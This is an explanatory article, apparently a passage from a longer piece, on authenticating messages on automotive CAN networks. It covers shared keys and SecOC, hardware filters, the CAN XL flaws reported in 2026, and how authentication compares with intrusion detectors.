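Keys are the hardest problem. Every message on a CAN bus goes to all units, and several may need to verify the same one, so the practical choice is a key shared by the whole group. Any member can then compute a valid tag for any message that the key protects. If an intruder takes over one member, the others can't tell its forgeries from genuine messages. *A Survey and Comparative Analysis of Security Properties of CAN Authentication Protocols*, by Lotto, Marchiori, Conti and colleagues at the University of Padua, compares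 15 protocols and reports that most focus on outsiders and leave cars exposed to this kind of insider.

A separate key for each pair of units would solve this, but 70 units would need up to 2,415 keys, and a steering angle that five units use would need five different tags 100 times a second. With digital signatures, the sender signs with a private key and receivers check with a public one, so they don't need to share a secret. But a receiver needs the complete signature, and a common type is 64 bytes long, which would fill eight CAN messages.

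Keys also complicate repairs. When a mechanic replaces certain control units in some Toyotas, the new unit can't communicate on the car's network until someone writes a security key to it, according to Toyota's *ECU Security Key Writing* (2020). The keys must also stay secret for as long as the car is on the road. Hackaday's *Extracting SecOC Keys from a 2021 Toyota RAV4 Prime* (2024) reports that two researchers recovered keys from a power steering unit in their possession. They ultimately wanted to run openpilot on such cars, where authentication blocks it as well as attackers.

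### False commands with valid tags

A tag proves only that the sender held the key, so a compromised planning computer can tag dangerous commands and the steering unit will carry them out.

Serag and colleagues give the example of a compromised brake unit that reports false brake values under its own identifier. Because the unit isn't impersonating another, catching it requires knowing how those values relate to the rest of the car. A better key system wouldn't prevent this attack, but it would keep the intruder from also forging other units' messages, such as steering commands.

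Authentication also doesn't guarantee that messages get through. An intruder can flood the bus without valid tags, because flooding works by occupying the bus. In a masquerade, the steering unit would reject the forged commands, but the genuine sender would still be silent. The masquerade therefore becomes a suspension attack, which leaves the car without steering commands. That is much better than obeying forged ones if the car has a safe fallback.

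### Blocking without a key

Some defences block forged messages without cryptography. The trade association CAN in Automation (CiA, 2025) describes transceivers already on the market that guard their own unit's identifiers. A transceiver is the chip that connects a control unit to the wires. If another unit uses a guarded identifier, the chip destroys the message before the other units accept it. Serag and colleagues consider this the most effective way for a unit to defend its own identity, and it takes no processing time from the unit's software.

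*CAN Disabler* (2026) restricts messages at the sender. It adds a list of permitted transmissions to a control unit's CAN controller, the component that applies the protocol's rules. If the list permits one message every 2 milliseconds, the controller blocks any extra ones. The check adds at most 6.25 microseconds, about three bits' time at 500 kilobits per second. This would stop a compromised entertainment unit from flooding the bus or sending steering commands. It can't stop the steering computer from sending a wrong angle on schedule, and it has no effect on a device that a thief wires in.

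A third option is to have one trusted device on the bus check every unit's tags. This device holds a different key for each unit, so no unit can forge another's messages, and receivers don't spend time on checks. *Caiba* (Wagner, Basels and colleagues, 2025) proposes a dedicated authenticator of this kind that lets receivers verify the true sender at once. The drawback is that the car depends on one more component.

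### How far production cars have got

Published accounts conflict on how many cars use authentication. Lotto and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "a practical lack of adoption persists in modern cars". Wiemer, Mutter and colleagues wrote in *Beyond Ethernet* (2025) that SecOC had been in use for over a decade in hundreds of millions of automotive systems. Several of them work for Bosch and NXP, which supply the industry, so they are well placed to know but also have products to sell.

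Both statements could be true. A "system" may be a single control unit, and a car has dozens. At 50 protected units per car, 300 million systems would equip only six million cars. A car could also count as using SecOC if it protects only a few of its messages.

Toyota's service bulletins are better evidence because mechanics have to act on them. The 2020 bulletin lists three vehicles for the 2021 model year: the RAV4 Prime, the Sienna hybrid and the Venza hybrid. Toyota's *ECU Security Key Writing* (2022) adds six more, including the Corolla Cross, the Tundra and the electric bZ4X, bringing the total with security keys to nine in under two years. The bulletins don't specify which messages carry tags. A buyer also can't tell from the model name whether a car has SecOC. Thieves got into Ian Tabor's RAV4 by injecting messages, while the plug-in RAV4 Prime was among the first cars with SecOC.

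Larger messages would remove one obstacle. CiA (2026) reported in June that most carmakers had already moved some of their networks to CAN FD, especially for engines and transmissions. CAN FD's 64-byte messages have space for a full 64-bit tag next to the signals.

### What CAN XL adds

CAN XL is the successor to CAN FD. Its messages hold up to 2,048 bytes, and CiA gives its top speed as 20 megabits per second, 20 times that of classic CAN. It can carry whole Ethernet frames, so carmakers can use it between the slower CAN networks and full Ethernet. An authentication tag takes up a negligible share of a message that large.

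CANsec, an optional add-on to CAN XL, moves authentication and encryption from software into the controller hardware. Wiemer and colleagues complained in December 2025 that its specification was still unfinished after several years, and suggested reusing MACsec, the established equivalent for Ethernet. In June 2026, CiA released a draft based on MACsec, which does not specify how units exchange keys. In July, only CiA members had access to the draft (CiA, 2026).

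CAN XL is still rare in production cars, but suppliers already promote its security. *11 reason to use CAN XL* (Lennartsson, 2026), a presentation from the network equipment maker Kvaser, lists "inherent detection of alien attacks" among the advantages, on the grounds that illegal messages are easy to recognise.

### Seven flaws in the new standard

An analysis presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026 found that several attacks on CAN XL were faster and harder to detect than similar ones on classic CAN. Zhaozhou Tang, Khaled Serag and four co-authors examined CAN XL's rules for sending messages and handling errors. According to Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026), the rules contain seven previously unknown flaws and keep every known weakness of the older versions. The team confirmed the seven flaws on commercial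 CAN XL hardware, in a test setup that imitates a vehicle's network.

CAN XL doesn't give attackers a new way into a car, since they must already control a computer on its internal network, but it does little to contain them once they are in. From one compromised unit, an attacker could replace messages, take another unit offline or send different information to different systems. The last attack is a problem for anyone who relies on a single detector, because the detector may not receive the same message as the steering unit.

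The flaws are in the standard, so products that follow it correctly have them too. Tang and co-authors proposed changes to the rules that would prevent several of the attacks, but not all. They also advised carmakers to add message authentication and systems that detect unusual activity. One company whose devices they tested has released a fix for the bugs they reported.

Both additions are needed because the attacks can replace messages or silence units. A tag can expose a replaced message if the attacker lacks the key, but it can't bring a silenced unit back. The published summary doesn't show how the attacks would affect a moving car, where fallback functions might or might not limit the harm.

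Correcting the rules now would cost less than correcting them later. Saman Zonouz, one of the researchers, said there was "a narrow window to get its security right" before carmakers build the standard into millions of vehicles. He expects CAN XL to become the main network for driver assistance. Texas Instruments' *How CAN XL fills the gap between CAN FD and Ethernet* (2026) notes that manufacturers are already choosing networks for vehicles that will enter production several years from now.

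### Does a new network solve the problem?

Serag and colleagues had predicted much of this in their review of 150 papers. They traced 14 types of attack on classic CAN to their causes, such as a shared line and a priority system that any unit can exploit, then looked for the same causes in the standards for newer networks. The table shows how many of the 14 types they expect to carry over. 10BASE-T1S is a kind of Ethernet in which units share one cable.

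| Network | Likely to carry over | Unlikely | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN FD | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| CAN XL, error handling on | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| CAN XL, error handling off | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| 10BASE-T1S | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Imaginary ideal network | 6 | 8 | 0 |

The last row describes a hypothetical ideal network in which each type of message has one authorised sender, no unit can block another, and units can quickly shut out a compromised member. Six attacks remain possible, including false data from a unit authorised to send it. No network design can prevent such false data, because the fault is in the unit.

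These predictions come from reading the standards, not from experiments. The CAN XL analysis later confirmed several of them, but five of its six authors also worked on the review, so it isn't an independent check.

The review also formally verified CANsec and MACsec, checking mathematically whether they have the properties they should. In the versions examined, both protect against outsiders but not against a compromised unit that holds the group's key. The new hardware therefore makes authentication faster but doesn't solve its hardest problem. CiA lists "authenticity of origin" among CANsec's aims, but CANsec can only authenticate the group until the key system can tell its members apart.

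Serag and colleagues conclude that CAN is more securable than people suppose. They found that none of the gaps in its defences has a cause unique to CAN, and that each newer network would inherit at least as many undefended attacks. This comparison doesn't show that CAN is secure, but it weakens the idea that carmakers must replace CAN to protect their vehicles. A carmaker could considerably improve the security of its existing buses with better transceivers and sensible use of tags.

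### What counts as an effective defence

Of the review's 107 papers with defences, 88 deal mainly with forged or altered messages, while only five deal mainly with keeping the network available. The review counts a defence as effective only if it prevents an attack, covers most forms of it, has at least some analysis behind it for CAN, and does not overburden the control units, the bus or the wiring.

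A detector that only raises an alert fails this test, however accurate it is. The test suits steering commands, which can cause a hazard before anyone acts on an alert, though it seems too strict for detectors that help a carmaker protect the rest of its fleet after the first attack.

A detector on the bus can also prevent injection if it judges a message before the message ends and destroys it, so that no other unit accepts it. The effective protection against impersonation described in the review depends on this combination of detection and destruction. The detector can judge a message by a tag or by the sender's electrical traits, but it needs a very low false positive rate to be usable.

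Prevention also changes the consequences of a false positive. At one false positive per 100,000 messages, a system that destroys suspicious messages would destroy about 60 genuine ones an hour. If they were scattered, hardly anyone would notice, because the next steering command arrives 10 milliseconds later. A detector that stopped the car 60 times an hour would be unusable. But false positives often come in bursts, and destroying a long run of genuine steering messages could be as bad as the attack.

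### Prerequisite or second layer

The two approaches cover different attacks. The table assumes authentication with a key that a group of units shares.

| Attack | Message authentication | Detector on the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Forged messages from a device without the key | Receivers reject them | Timing usually reveals them if the genuine ones continue |
| Masquerade by a device without the key | Receivers reject the forgeries, but the genuine messages are missing | Catches some, from the values or the sender's traits |
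| Genuine sender silenced | No help | Missing messages reveal it |
| Flooding | No help | Easy to detect, but an alert doesn't clear the line |
| Forgery by another unit that holds the key | No help | Same chance as without authentication |
| False command from the rightful sender | No help | Only a check against the car's surroundings could reveal it |

For the first two rows, authentication is clearly better. It works on the first forged message, needs no baseline of normal driving, and doesn't become obsolete when a software update changes the timing. It lets a carmaker trust a steering unit to refuse an outsider's commands without needing a reliable anomaly detector first. To that extent, authentication is a better first requirement for automation than detection. Control units accept commands without proof because of a design choice, which carmakers can change.

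The argument still holds for the bottom row, where detectors are weakest. Authentication can't help, and neither can a timing rule, because the rightful sender is on schedule. The remaining option is to test whether the command makes sense given the road, the car's motion and the driver's input. Serag and colleagues call for research on such checks but expect difficulties, including secret designs and the uncertainty of real driving. If a self-driving car had a dependable check just before the actuators, it would matter much less how the false command got there. Such a check would be more like a safety limit than like the detectors researchers have tested on recorded traffic.

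That makes the ordinary detector a second layer of defense in a new car. It can reveal that someone has taken over a unit, show a carmaker that many cars have the same problem, and monitor messages too unimportant to authenticate. It is still necessary because authentication doesn't cover four rows of the table.

Adding tags to an older car means changing the software of every unit that sends or receives the protected messages, and some units may lack the processing power. A detector only has to listen, so it can be added without altering the rest of the car, as Lotto and colleagues also point out. For most cars already on the road, a detector may be the only one of the two that a carmaker could realistically install.
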